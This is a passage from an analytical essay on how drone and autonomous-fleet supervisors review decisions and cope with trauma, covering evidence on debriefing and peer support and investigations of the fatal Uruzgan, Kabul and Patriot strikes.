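Only six of the 46 samples came from real work, where the gain was 0.56 standard deviations, and the rest came from simulations. Many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random. Gains were also larger when somebody rated the performance (1.07) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.58). Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* and found an overall gain of 0.79. But QIC-WD notes in its summary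 of their work that most of the rigorous studies still came from training.

A crew may not need an expert to lead the review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that reviews with a facilitator were about three times as effective as those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. According to QIC-WD, the later analysis found that team reviews worked better when teams led them themselves. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised trial, found that teamwork scores improved by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without, although participants thought the facilitated sessions were more effective.

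Keiser and Arthur also found that objective records of the event help. Drone crews should benefit from this, since their cameras and software record most of what they saw and did. But the recordings often can't show whether the people on the boat were hostile. The crew can still ask whether it looked for nets and crates, and whether anyone had doubts and kept quiet about them. If it judges itself only by whether the strike went smoothly, it may learn to repeat a careless decision that happened to cause no trouble.

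Outside trials, the evidence linking reviews to good teamwork and safety is correlational. *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths* cites hospital research linking reviews to more helping, work sharing and speaking up. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* cites a survey of 67 fire crews, where those that held reviews more often had a stronger sense that their crew took safety seriously. However, crews that already talk openly are probably more willing to hold reviews.

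### Talking through a traumatic event

Psychological debriefing has done much worse in trials. In *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 randomised trials of single debriefing sessions for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial, people who were debriefed had about two and a half times the odds of PTSD a year later, compared with those who were not. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

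Defenders of debriefing reasonably object to using those trials to judge its value for crews. Stileman and Jones point out that the participants were individual members of the public, such as burns patients and people injured on the road, while Mitchell designed the method for groups of colleagues. Some sessions lasted less than an hour, and some facilitators had little training. In the two trials that reported harm, the debriefed patients had worse injuries to begin with. Adjusting for this removed the apparent harm in one trial and left it only marginally significant in the other.

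Stileman and Jones therefore looked only at trauma at work. Studies that measured people before and after debriefing, with no comparison group, showed a very large improvement of 1.78 standard deviations. Randomised trials showed an improvement of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Most people get better in the weeks after a shock whatever anyone does, so the improvement measured without a comparison group includes that recovery as well as any effect of debriefing.

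Combining the randomised and non-randomised comparisons gave a benefit of 0.11, which was still not statistically significant. Single sessions alone showed a small but significant benefit of 0.19. Only two of these studies offered more than one session, which is too few to conclude that one session is better than several.

People often like debriefing even when it doesn't change their symptoms. Stileman and Jones cite a review of support for workers in dangerous jobs, most of it based on psychological debriefing. Symptoms did not change in 12 of the review's studies, but participants in half of those studies still found the sessions helpful. Comfort has some value, but a force that surveys its crews about satisfaction could mistake comfort for protection against illness.

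*Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found some benefits from longer programmes, but the evidence was too uncertain to recommend them for everyone exposed to a traumatic event. *Deployment-related mental health support* reports that all the NATO members and allies it compares had formally dropped single-session psychological debriefing. Their commanders still hold operational reviews after incidents, but these countries otherwise favour "watchful waiting", in which commanders, chaplains and clinicians encourage rest, food and contact with friends while most people recover by themselves.

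### Soldiers returning from combat

The US Army's Battlemind programme adapted group debriefing and training for soldiers coming home. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* (Eșanu, van Ee and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers assigned 1,060 soldiers, by platoon, to Battlemind debriefing, Battlemind training in a small or large group, or an ordinary class on stress.

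Four months later, soldiers who had seen the most combat had fewer PTSD symptoms after any version of Battlemind than after the stress class. The difference was largest for the debriefing, at 0.21 standard deviations, which means the average debriefed soldier would have fewer symptoms than about 58% of those who took the class. Sleep also improved in this group. Soldiers with less exposure showed no benefit for PTSD, although large-group training reduced depression regardless of exposure. *Study finds 'Battlemind' is beneficial* (Montgomery, 2009) reports that the researchers described the results as "small but significant".

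Eșanu and colleagues suggest that programmes with more sessions work better, and list Battlemind debriefing as having 26 sessions. Stileman and Jones list the same trial as a single debriefing session, so 26 may be the number of groups that met. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the trial is poor evidence that more sessions work better.

An earlier trial with 952 American soldiers found even smaller benefits from Mitchell's method. Among soldiers with high exposure, it reduced PTSD symptoms and aggression by about 0.1 standard deviations each. The debriefed soldiers had slightly more alcohol problems than the others, but those with high exposure felt better supported by the organisation than similar soldiers who received no help.

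These soldiers had finished a deployment. Many Reaper crews are back on watch the next night, so they have no obvious equivalent of a single session held when soldiers come home. But if the pattern holds for Reaper crews, a force should concentrate help on the people who have seen the most deaths instead of giving everyone the same class.

### Trauma Risk Management

British forces use a peer programme called Trauma Risk Management (TRiM), which is closer to screening than to treatment. According to *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*, specially trained unit members of all ranks look for colleagues who may become ill after a traumatic event and refer them for help if necessary. In two of the military studies that Eșanu and colleagues review, the contact took place at least 72 hours after the event and again a month later.

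The navy tested TRiM before the forces adopted it. Greenberg, Langston and colleagues (2010), in *A cluster randomized controlled trial to determine the efficacy of Trauma Risk Management*, randomly chose six of 12 warships to use it. After 12 to 18 months, neither psychological health nor stigma had changed significantly in either group, but the TRiM ships scored modestly better on how well the organisation functioned. The ships had met few traumatic incidents, so TRiM had little opportunity to prevent illness. TRiM did no obvious damage in the trial, which matters after the experience with debriefing.

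Studies without random assignment are hard to interpret because the people who get TRiM are usually the worst affected. In *Trauma risk management*, Hunt, Jones and colleagues studied 723 police officers and support staff after a gunman killed several people in Cumbria in 2010. The 42% who received some form of TRiM reported the highest exposure. Eșanu and colleagues report that TRiM was associated with less sickness absence among police, particularly in junior ranks. Among 638 British military personnel, those who received TRiM were more likely than others exposed to trauma to have persistent mental health problems, but also more likely to seek professional help. Whether that result counts as a success depends on whether the aim is to reduce symptoms or to get people to seek professional help.

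### Does a close crew protect its members?

Many studies have found that people with supportive colleagues have fewer symptoms. Eșanu and colleagues cite research on firefighters in which those who felt less supported by colleagues and supervisors tended to have more PTSD symptoms later. This is better evidence than a single survey because the researchers measured support first. But a well-run fire station may have both friendlier crews and more reasonable shifts, and the shifts could explain the difference in symptoms.

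Illness can also damage friendships. Someone who is irritable, sleeps badly and avoids reminders of work may drift away from the crew, and people who are ill would then report less support in surveys. In a ten-day programme for Canadian veterans, both support and PTSD symptoms improved, but support did not predict the change in symptoms.

Experiments could separate these explanations by giving some crews more support than others, but the evidence is limited. *Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries* reports favourable results from three randomised trials of peer support, but each measured a different outcome: mental health, use of peer support or sick leave. Eșanu and colleagues group together three observational studies of other peer programmes. Two found improvements but had no comparison group. The third, of 222 Canadian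 social service employees, had a comparison group and found no significant effect.

A force therefore can't assume that a close crew will offset long hours or frequent exposure to deaths, and it can't use good morale to justify cutting rest. None of this is a reason to isolate supervisors.

### Psychologists and chaplains inside the unit

The US Air Force has placed psychologists and chaplains with security clearances in some of its drone and intelligence units. Operators can discuss secret missions with them, which they may be unable to do with a civilian therapist. A psychologist who knows the work can also notice when an operator who has not yet asked for help has stopped joining in.

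Few people ask for support. *Mental health & resilience in crews of emergency medical service helicopters* (Ziehr, Kramer and Pracz, 2026) found 1,383 potentially stressful missions over two years at a German air-rescue service, including suicides and gravely ill children, but only four contacts seeking support. The paper suggests that the crews already got what they needed from debriefing one another. People may also have been reluctant to be seen asking. In a 2009 survey of British forces in Iraq, a tenth wanted more support, but most of those feared that asking would harm their career or reputation.

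Having a psychologist a few doors away doesn't remove pilots' fear of seeking help if the psychologist can also ground them. Crews need to know in advance what the psychologist must report and to whom. Chaplains usually can't ground anyone, but not everyone wants to talk to one. In a survey of 412 Canadian Coast Guard personnel cited by Eșanu and colleagues, people preferred to turn to doctors, spouses and friends, and put leaders and chaplains last. Emergency workers studied in *Mental health and help seeking among trauma-exposed emergency service staff* thought peer support suited them but worried about its confidentiality and the competence of the people providing it.

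A fair trial of embedded care could assign staff with security clearances to some squadrons a year before others. Researchers should count missed errors and requests for a second opinion as well as diagnoses, since better access to a psychologist may at first increase the number of diagnoses.

### Reflection during the watch

Reflection can affect the decision to strike only if it happens while the crew can still hold fire. Support after a strike comes too late to help the people on the targeted boat.

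The simplest method is a pause before any irreversible action. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026), a proposal for software that helps people reason, asks users whether their judgement would change after 15 minutes or overnight, and states that even a minimal delay improves accuracy. That may be true for a person considering a single question alone, but a supervisor responsible for other aircraft will probably spend the delay answering their requests and return to the decision with less idea of what is happening. *Reflective Computing* (2026) argues that reflection depends on pace, time and silence, and that adding a prompt to an interface built to keep people busy provides only part of what is needed. A useful pause in an armed fleet would delay routine requests as well as weapon use.

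A crew could also appoint a dissenter, whose job for that watch is to find the best reason why a hostile label might be wrong. This makes it easier for a junior member to object, because objecting is part of the job. But the others may learn to discount objections from someone who is obliged to make them, and the role could become as habitual as the checks at the British nuclear operator. Rotating the role would help, as would requiring the dissenter to name something the crew can look for, such as fishing gear or a second boat, instead of just asking "Are we sure?"

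Software can display similar questions. Researchers sometimes call a program that questions the user's reasons a reflection machine. It might prompt the supervisor to say which feature made the boat look hostile and what they would expect to see if it were a fishing boat, instead of displaying its confidence in the label. Answering takes time, and people learn to click through questions they see every few minutes. In Skitka's experiment, showing the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no significant difference. The questions would have to be rare, specific and hard to answer without looking at the picture.

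The answers should also change what the software does. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) describes a system that reflects by monitoring its surroundings and its own behaviour, modelling its own knowledge, and setting new goals, with people essential to each step. If supervisors keep rejecting labels made in heavy rain, for example, the software should start flagging all such labels as doubtful, so that each supervisor doesn't have to discover the same fault.

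### How much time a decision allows

Combat sometimes leaves no time for any of this, but much of the shortage of time arises because crews notice problems late. A boat travelling at 20 knots takes nearly ten minutes to cover six kilometres. If nobody questions its label until it is 600 metres from a ship, the crew has about one minute. A crew with spare capacity can start thinking about the label sooner.

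Commanders could decide in advance how much reflection each kind of decision requires:

| Time available | Example | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 seconds | A missile approaching a ship | Apply limits it has agreed and rehearsed beforehand |
| One or two minutes | An unknown boat close to a ship | Make two separate judgements and look for one innocent explanation |
| Ten minutes or more | The same boat several kilometres away | Send another aircraft, hear the dissenter and consult a commander |
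| Hours or days | A planned strike on a building | Have people outside the crew review the evidence |

A crew has to reflect on the fastest decisions before the watch, when it can discuss which objects the software may attack and what should happen if nobody answers. With slower decisions, a crew that still disagrees can keep watching a boat that poses no immediate danger.

Waiting is risky, since the boat may really be armed. A commander who requires ten minutes of discussion for every target would sometimes endanger friendly forces. It is also a mistake to design every decision around the missile, because a crew with ten minutes to decide then gets the same display and 15-second veto as a crew with no time to spare.

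Very short pauses may help people recover. Eșanu and colleagues describe a programme in which 116 emergency workers learned to stop for 10 to 15 seconds after attempting to resuscitate a patient. Afterwards, staff reported more time to regroup and fewer intrusive memories, but also more pressure to return to work too quickly. The programme had no comparison group. A supervisor on watch would need someone else to take the next call, even during a pause that short.

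### What reflection costs in staff

In the example with 24 aircraft, calls for help occupy 53% of three supervisors' time. If each supervisor spends ten minutes of every hour reflecting, the same calls take up 64% of their remaining time. With two supervisors, the share rises from 80% to 96%, which leaves almost no spare time to handle a surge in calls.

Spending 12 extra seconds on every call produces the same percentages. In the fixed-fleet version of the model, it raises the average wait from 7 to 14 seconds with three supervisors, and from 43 to 81 seconds with two. If the crew saves the time for hostile labels, and these again make up one call in ten, three supervisors who each set aside ten minutes an hour can all discuss each label for about a minute.

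Such discussions are harder to fit in than one would expect from the percentages, because people have to stop work at the same time. If two of the three supervisors talk about a strike for ten minutes, about 16 calls arrive and the third can answer only ten. If all three stop, about half the aircraft will need help before the supervisors return. For one person to cover alone and be busy only 80% of the time, the crew would have to put half of its aircraft somewhere they need no attention.

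With a fourth supervisor, two can talk while two answer calls. But staffing one more seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If each supervisor spends 17 to 24 hours a week at the controls, as in the calculation for Reaper pilots, filling that seat takes seven to ten more people.

Reviewing decisions after the shift takes far less staff time. If three crews of three each stay for 18 minutes a day, the average length in the studies by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, the reviews take about 19 hours a week, or roughly one more person. The next crew must already be at the controls when each review begins. A force short of staff should therefore probably start with these reviews, which also have the best evidence behind them, although they can only improve later decisions.

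### When support hardens a crew against doubt

Comforting supervisors can make it harder for them to admit a mistake. A supervisor who says "I think we got that wrong" may need to hear that sleeplessness and guilt are normal. But if friends answer that nobody could have known, the supervisor may feel better and stop asking whether the mistake could have been foreseen. Programmes are right to normalise distress, but they shouldn't reassure people about a decision that no one has examined.

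Members of a close crew have more to lose from an argument, so they may keep quiet to protect a friend or avoid tension on shift, and then take one another's silence as agreement. Detachment can also be mistaken for resilience. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* suggests that drone operators' emotional distance may reflect moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. A crew could encourage this through jokes and slang, and its members could still describe it afterwards as very supportive.

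Closeness could instead make it easier to voice a doubt, because people may trust close colleagues not to hold it against them. *Laborious but Elaborate* notes that clinical debriefings depend on psychological safety, the confidence that one can speak without punishment or humiliation, even across ranks. In the Battlemind trial, soldiers considered the debriefing the most effective version for unit cohesion. The trial measured distress, symptoms, sleep and opinions of the programme, so it can't show whether closer platoons were more or less willing to question an order.

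A force can reduce the risk by separating emotional support from review. One person supports the supervisors, and another leads them through the recordings, preferably someone from a different crew who isn't friends with them. Each supervisor writes down what they saw and doubted before the discussion, and the most junior speaks first. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli point out that people become defensive when they expect punishment, so the review shouldn't be used to make decisions about anyone's career. If someone may have died because of a mistake, a separate investigation has to establish who is accountable, using the original logs and not what people admitted during the review.

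Commanders who already insert recordings of harmless boats with false hostile labels could also measure a support programme's effect directly, by comparing how often crews object before and after it begins. A crew that reports better morale but catches fewer false labels has become more comfortable but also more likely to endanger the people it watches.

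## Investigations of fatal errors made by supervising teams

Researchers can use recordings of harmless boats to test whether a crew objects to a false label, but no lives are at stake. To learn how teams behave with real weapons, they rely mostly on investigations of attacks that killed the wrong people. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2021, large American teams watched civilians for a long time, mistook them for attackers and killed them. In Iraq in 2003, small Patriot missile crews had seconds to stop their system from shooting down friendly aircraft. None of these people supervised an autonomous fleet, and a machine identified the target only in the Patriot cases. The Afghan strikes are still useful because so many people had a chance to notice the mistake.

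### Uruzgan, February 2010

On the morning of 21 February 2010, three vehicles full of civilians were driving through the mountains of central Afghanistan. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes the passengers as people from poor villages, including students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and people with medical appointments. American special forces and Afghan soldiers were hunting insurgents near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province. They mistook the convoy for a Taliban force trying to outflank them, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, and American helicopters fired missiles at it. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gave an official count of up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15 dead.

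The people who watched, judged and attacked the convoy were spread across two continents:

| Place | People | Part in the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Hurlburt Field, Florida | Six analysts and supervisors | Watched the drone's video and typed reports |
| Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | Predator pilot, sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator | Flew the drone and described what they saw |
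| With the soldiers or at a nearby command post | Air controller | Passed messages between the drone crew and the captain |
| Near Khod | Army captain commanding the soldiers | Ordered the strike |
| In the air | Helicopter crews | Fired the missiles |

HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes how the Florida cell worked. One analyst watched the video while another typed conclusions about it. The conclusions went to two "screeners", who sent them by text chat to the coordinator in Nevada. The chief screener, a civilian contractor, outranked the second, a junior Air Force officer who was also her husband. Her seniority and their marriage both gave him reason not to contradict her, though he may still have voiced any doubts he had.

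An observation could pass from the analyst through the typist, a screener, the coordinator, the pilot and the air controller before reaching the captain, a total of six handovers. If each handover preserved a doubt nine times out of ten, the doubt would reach the captain only 53% of the time. Team members can catch one another's mistakes when they examine a target separately, but adding people to relay messages mostly creates more chances to lose information.

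An AC-130 gunship supporting the soldiers left at 5:34 a.m., and the Predator pilot told his crew, "All right, so it's us." Around the same time, a commander in Florida "doubled up every position", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, because tracking several vehicles and dozens of people required more people watching. The extra analysts might have spotted a detail sooner, but they had the same narrow view and couldn't see anything the camera missed.

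### Where the doubt was lost

Two children appeared near the vehicles before the strike. But the Predator crew led the captain to believe that the vehicles contained only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, wrote that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*.

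The captain had other reasons to be suspicious. Intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack his force. His air controller was also pressing for positive identification of a hostile target, which he said they needed "to start dropping".

The convoy's route then seemed to confirm the threat whichever way it went. Before dawn it was three and a half miles from the soldiers and approaching them, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. When it later turned away, the captain took this to mean that the enemy was manoeuvring and that the convoy carried an important insurgent, according to an account quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015). If driving towards the soldiers also counted as a sign of attack, the passengers could not have shown by their route that they were harmless.

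The helicopter crews arrived late and knew the least about the convoy. According to the same account, they heard that it had at least three weapons and 21 men of military age, but nobody mentioned adolescents or children. The analysts' uncertain observations had become a count of men and weapons, so the crews had little to question.

Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians* reports that McHale also blamed the command posts, which functioned poorly and failed to give the captain evidence and analysis about the vehicles. In a statement, the US Air Force (2010) listed problems with communication, experience and decision-making among ground and air units, including special operations forces and operations centres in Afghanistan. The Air Force had an interest in spreading the blame beyond its own crew, but McHale's criticism of the command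 posts supports its wider account.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American strike cell followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a Hellfire missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children.

Three days earlier, a suicide attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. The strike cell, based in Qatar, was expecting another. The cell and the commanders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in the 36 hours before the strike, according to a briefing published by CENTCOM, the US military command for the region. Some of the intelligence mentioned a white Corolla, a very common car in Afghanistan. The cell began following Ahmadi's car after it stopped at a compound that analysts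 linked to ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's Inspector General, acknowledged in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) that the cell never found the Corolla it was looking for.

Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, uses 66 pages of an earlier military investigation, which The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. They show how analysts and officials interpreted ordinary events:

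| What they saw | What they thought it meant | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi collected a computer bag | It might hold explosives, as a similar bag had at the airport | He was picking up his employer's laptop |
| The car took an "erratic route" | The driver was avoiding cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man shut a gate behind the car and someone ran across the courtyard | They were preparing an attack | He had come home, and children ran to meet him |

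Said concluded that the strike resulted from execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. Confirmation bias can have a large effect even when everyone is honest. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a car contains a bomb, and analysts then make five independent observations. If each is three times as likely for a bomber as for an ordinary driver, the probability rises to 71%. If each is equally likely for both, the probability should stay at 1%. People who expect a bomb can easily treat a bag or an indirect route as stronger evidence than it is.

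Adding people to the team does little to correct this if they all start with the same suspicion. Said interviewed 22 people directly involved in the strike and found that they genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. Analysts could also pass the suspicion on through their choice of words. One described a box that five men had "gingerly loaded" into the car. That wording would make it harder for a colleague to imagine harmless cargo than if the analyst had written only that five men put a box in a car.

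### The checks that failed in Kabul

The teams operating the aircraft could give the strike cell more context only through a secure chat, according to Air Force Magazine. The cell was also tracking several vehicles and possible threats at once, so a doubt typed into the chat arrived among many other messages.

The drone's video showed evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the strike, but the team missed it. Said told reporters that the child was not "100 percent obvious" even to people who watched the recording afterwards, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). A CIA drone also observed children moments before the missile hit, Khan reports. That was probably too late to help, but it suggests that a second camera can show something the first one misses. This is useful only if the second camera's operators can reach the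 strike cell in time.

The team may also have had more time than it used. One witness told investigators that new intelligence had indicated the airport attack would not happen until the next day, but members of the team fired because they worried that they would lose the car. Eight hours of watching had not improved the identification, because the team had treated each ambiguous event as further reason for suspicion instead of using it to check whether the suspicion was right.

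In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), Sami Said recommended three improvements for strikes in cities when time is short: procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

Sharing more information could worsen confirmation bias if the strike cell sends its theory along with its evidence. Analysts who know that the cell suspects a car bomb will probably look for signs of one. The cell could instead send one analyst the video and the times of the car's stops, and ask for a separate judgement before explaining what it suspects. Another person could spend the final minutes before the strike looking only for civilians. Neither measure would be certain to catch the mistake, but both would give someone a reason to look for evidence against the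 strike.

Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the US drone programme, told The Intercept that such recommendations had followed many earlier incidents. He thought they did not address the deeper problem of faulty intelligence. In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan that included training on cognitive bias and "civilian harm assessment cells", but Khan found that the Pentagon was still developing the policy the following January.

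### Patriot crews with 15 seconds

The Kabul team had hours to question its theory, while the Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use Patriot as an example of a commission error. They argue that an organisation's training, doctrine and procedures can build in automation bias. The US Army's approach to Patriot favoured trusting the system, while the US Navy's approach to its AEGIS combat system favoured human judgement. However, the paper also discusses an AEGIS case in which people did harm because they were biased against the automation.

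A second opinion is hard to get in 15 seconds. If one person takes five seconds to read the display and five to describe the problem to a colleague, the colleague has five seconds left to understand it and act. Two people could study the display at the same time, but a faulty display could mislead them both.

Most of the checking therefore has to happen beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, in which people decide before a problem arises, from realtime control, in which they decide as it happens. Prior control gives them longer to think, but they know less about the eventual situation. A crew could, for example, forbid automatic fire into a corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to base. This would protect those aircraft but make an enemy missile in the same corridor harder to stop.

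### Comparing the three cases

The Afghan teams had more people and much more time than the Patriot crews, and still made fatal mistakes.

| | Uruzgan | Kabul | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At least 11, before the Florida cell grew, plus helicopter crews | 22 interviewees directly involved | A small crew |
| Time to question the target | More than 40 minutes | About 8 hours | About 15 seconds |
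| Independent information | Little after the gunship left | Several sources, but one shared suspicion | Little beyond the system's own display |
| Power to stop | The captain who ordered the strike | Officials who authorised the strike | The crew, if it vetoed in time |

In Uruzgan, the people with the most direct view of the video had the best reasons for doubt, but they did not make the decision. The captain, who could hold fire, got much of his information secondhand. The Patriot crews could stop the system themselves but lacked the time and reliable information to know when they should.

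A sensible rule for a fleet would let anyone who reports possible civilians delay the attack while somebody checks. False alarms would be dangerous when friendly soldiers really are at risk. The AC-130's commander told McHale that his crew had known the soldiers near Khod would be in greater danger once the gunship left. The length of the delay should depend on how soon the target could do harm, as with time for reflection.

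These cases don't show how AI that proposes large numbers of targets affects such checks. The Pentagon's investigation of the 2026 strike on an Iranian girls' school, in which Maven may have played a part, could help if it establishes how many people reviewed the target and how long they had.

### Many hands, or the nearest operator

Decisions to kill can easily run into the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute that nobody is clearly responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite research that divides the use of lethal force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. An analyst can say that the pilot passed on the report badly, the pilot can say that the captain gave the order, and the captain can say that he relied on both of them, and each may be partly right.

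Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and put an operator in the "moral crumple zone", where one person takes the blame for a badly designed system. Blaming a Patriot crew for failing to overrule a misleading display in 15 seconds would be a clear example. Longo argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator when an organisation hasn't assigned accountability by role.

Critics of large teams can point to Kabul as evidence that teams dilute responsibility. In his report, Said blamed "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". He found no crime and left any discipline to the chain of command. Two senior commanders then reviewed the report and made no recommendations about accountability, according to *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* (Hadley, 2021).

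The team's size may not explain why nobody was punished. Said thought the team had made an honest and reasonable mistake, and he might have reached the same conclusion about one person acting alone. Punishing honest mistakes could also make people less willing to admit them. But a finding that the process failed is incomplete unless somebody is responsible for fixing it.

Each member's responsibility also doesn't necessarily shrink as a team grows. If three people each know that a car contains children, and any of them could stop the strike by speaking up, each can be fully responsible for staying silent.

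Defenders of teams therefore propose giving everyone a named role, making one commander accountable for the final decision, and recording who raised a doubt and who overruled it. Longo warns that logs and formal authorisations can document control without supporting anyone's judgement. Operators may keep their formal responsibility while losing any practical way to interrupt or disagree.

### Testing the reply on Uruzgan

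The Uruzgan team already had much of what its defenders would recommend. The people in Florida and Nevada had defined jobs, and one captain gave the order. McHale could also reconstruct the events in detail. The investigation file, released as the Department of Defense's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011), runs to 28 parts. All this helped him establish who had done what, but it did not protect the people in the convoy.

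The roles were also less clear outside the Florida cell than inside it. When McHale, the general investigating the strike, interviewed the chief screener, he was surprised to learn that she was a civilian and asked, "What company do you work for?" The captain had ordered the strike partly on the basis of her analysis. If McHale didn't know who she was, the captain probably hadn't known much about her either, or how far to trust her judgement.

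The Predator crew deserved some of the blame McHale gave it. Unlike the Patriot crews, it had time to look again and access to information that contradicted its account, so it was not simply a moral crumple zone. Still, a newspaper headline about the drone crew could easily leave readers unaware of the failures at the command posts. The people in the helicopters were nearest the weapons but had received a misleading account of the target. McHale mainly blamed people further away, which shows that blame does not always fall on the nearest operator.

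A record of dissent would have been more useful if it had reached the captain before he gave the order. A rule could have required the controller to read him any report of a child in the analyst's own words and wait for him to acknowledge it. He might still have ordered the strike, because he believed his soldiers were in danger. But he would have known when he decided that children might be present, and he would clearly have been accountable for that decision.

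The other defenders' proposals deal more with what happens after a strike than before it. They are still worth adopting, because an armed force can't correct a mistake without knowing who made it and why. For a crew of three supervising 24 aircraft, this would mean recording each person's judgement separately and noting who was too busy to look.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators usually study mistakes that killed people. If an analyst notices a child and the crew holds fire, there may be no investigation and no public record of the check that worked. The Uruzgan and Kabul investigations therefore can't show how often large teams catch errors, or whether smaller teams would have caught fewer.

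The same problem affects conclusions about causes. Analysts were suspicious early on in both Afghan cases, but they probably are before most justified strikes too, since suspicion is often why they start watching someone. To measure the danger of early suspicion, researchers would need to compare how crews treated innocent explanations in good and bad decisions.

The New York Times obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East. One concerns a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, which followed American forces seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. A review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike. The records show that such misreadings happened in more than a few famous cases, but they cover only incidents in which someone reported harm to civilians.

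Records of near misses would be better than investigations of fatal errors for studying how teams catch mistakes. The official US study *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) set up a military web page to collect lessons from near-incidents as well as incidents. A force could also record how many people were watching, how much time they had, who objected and what made the others listen. It would need to include mistaken objections, because a crew could catch every mistake by objecting to everything.

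Hindsight makes some errors look more obvious than they were. Said's investigation lasted 45 days, while the strike cell had eight hours and several other threats to follow. Investigators also knew that children were at the compound, so they knew what to look for in the video. A fairer test would be to mix the recording with recordings of real attackers, show them to analysts who didn't know the outcome, and give the analysts as long as the original team had.

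What an investigation finds can also depend on who conducts it. Within about 20 minutes of the Kabul strike, members of the strike team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that the strike had killed at least three children. Yet CENTCOM said that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, and the Pentagon acknowledged its mistake only after journalists had investigated. Said's full report is classified, so outsiders can't check how he weighed the evidence or whether he overlooked a warning.
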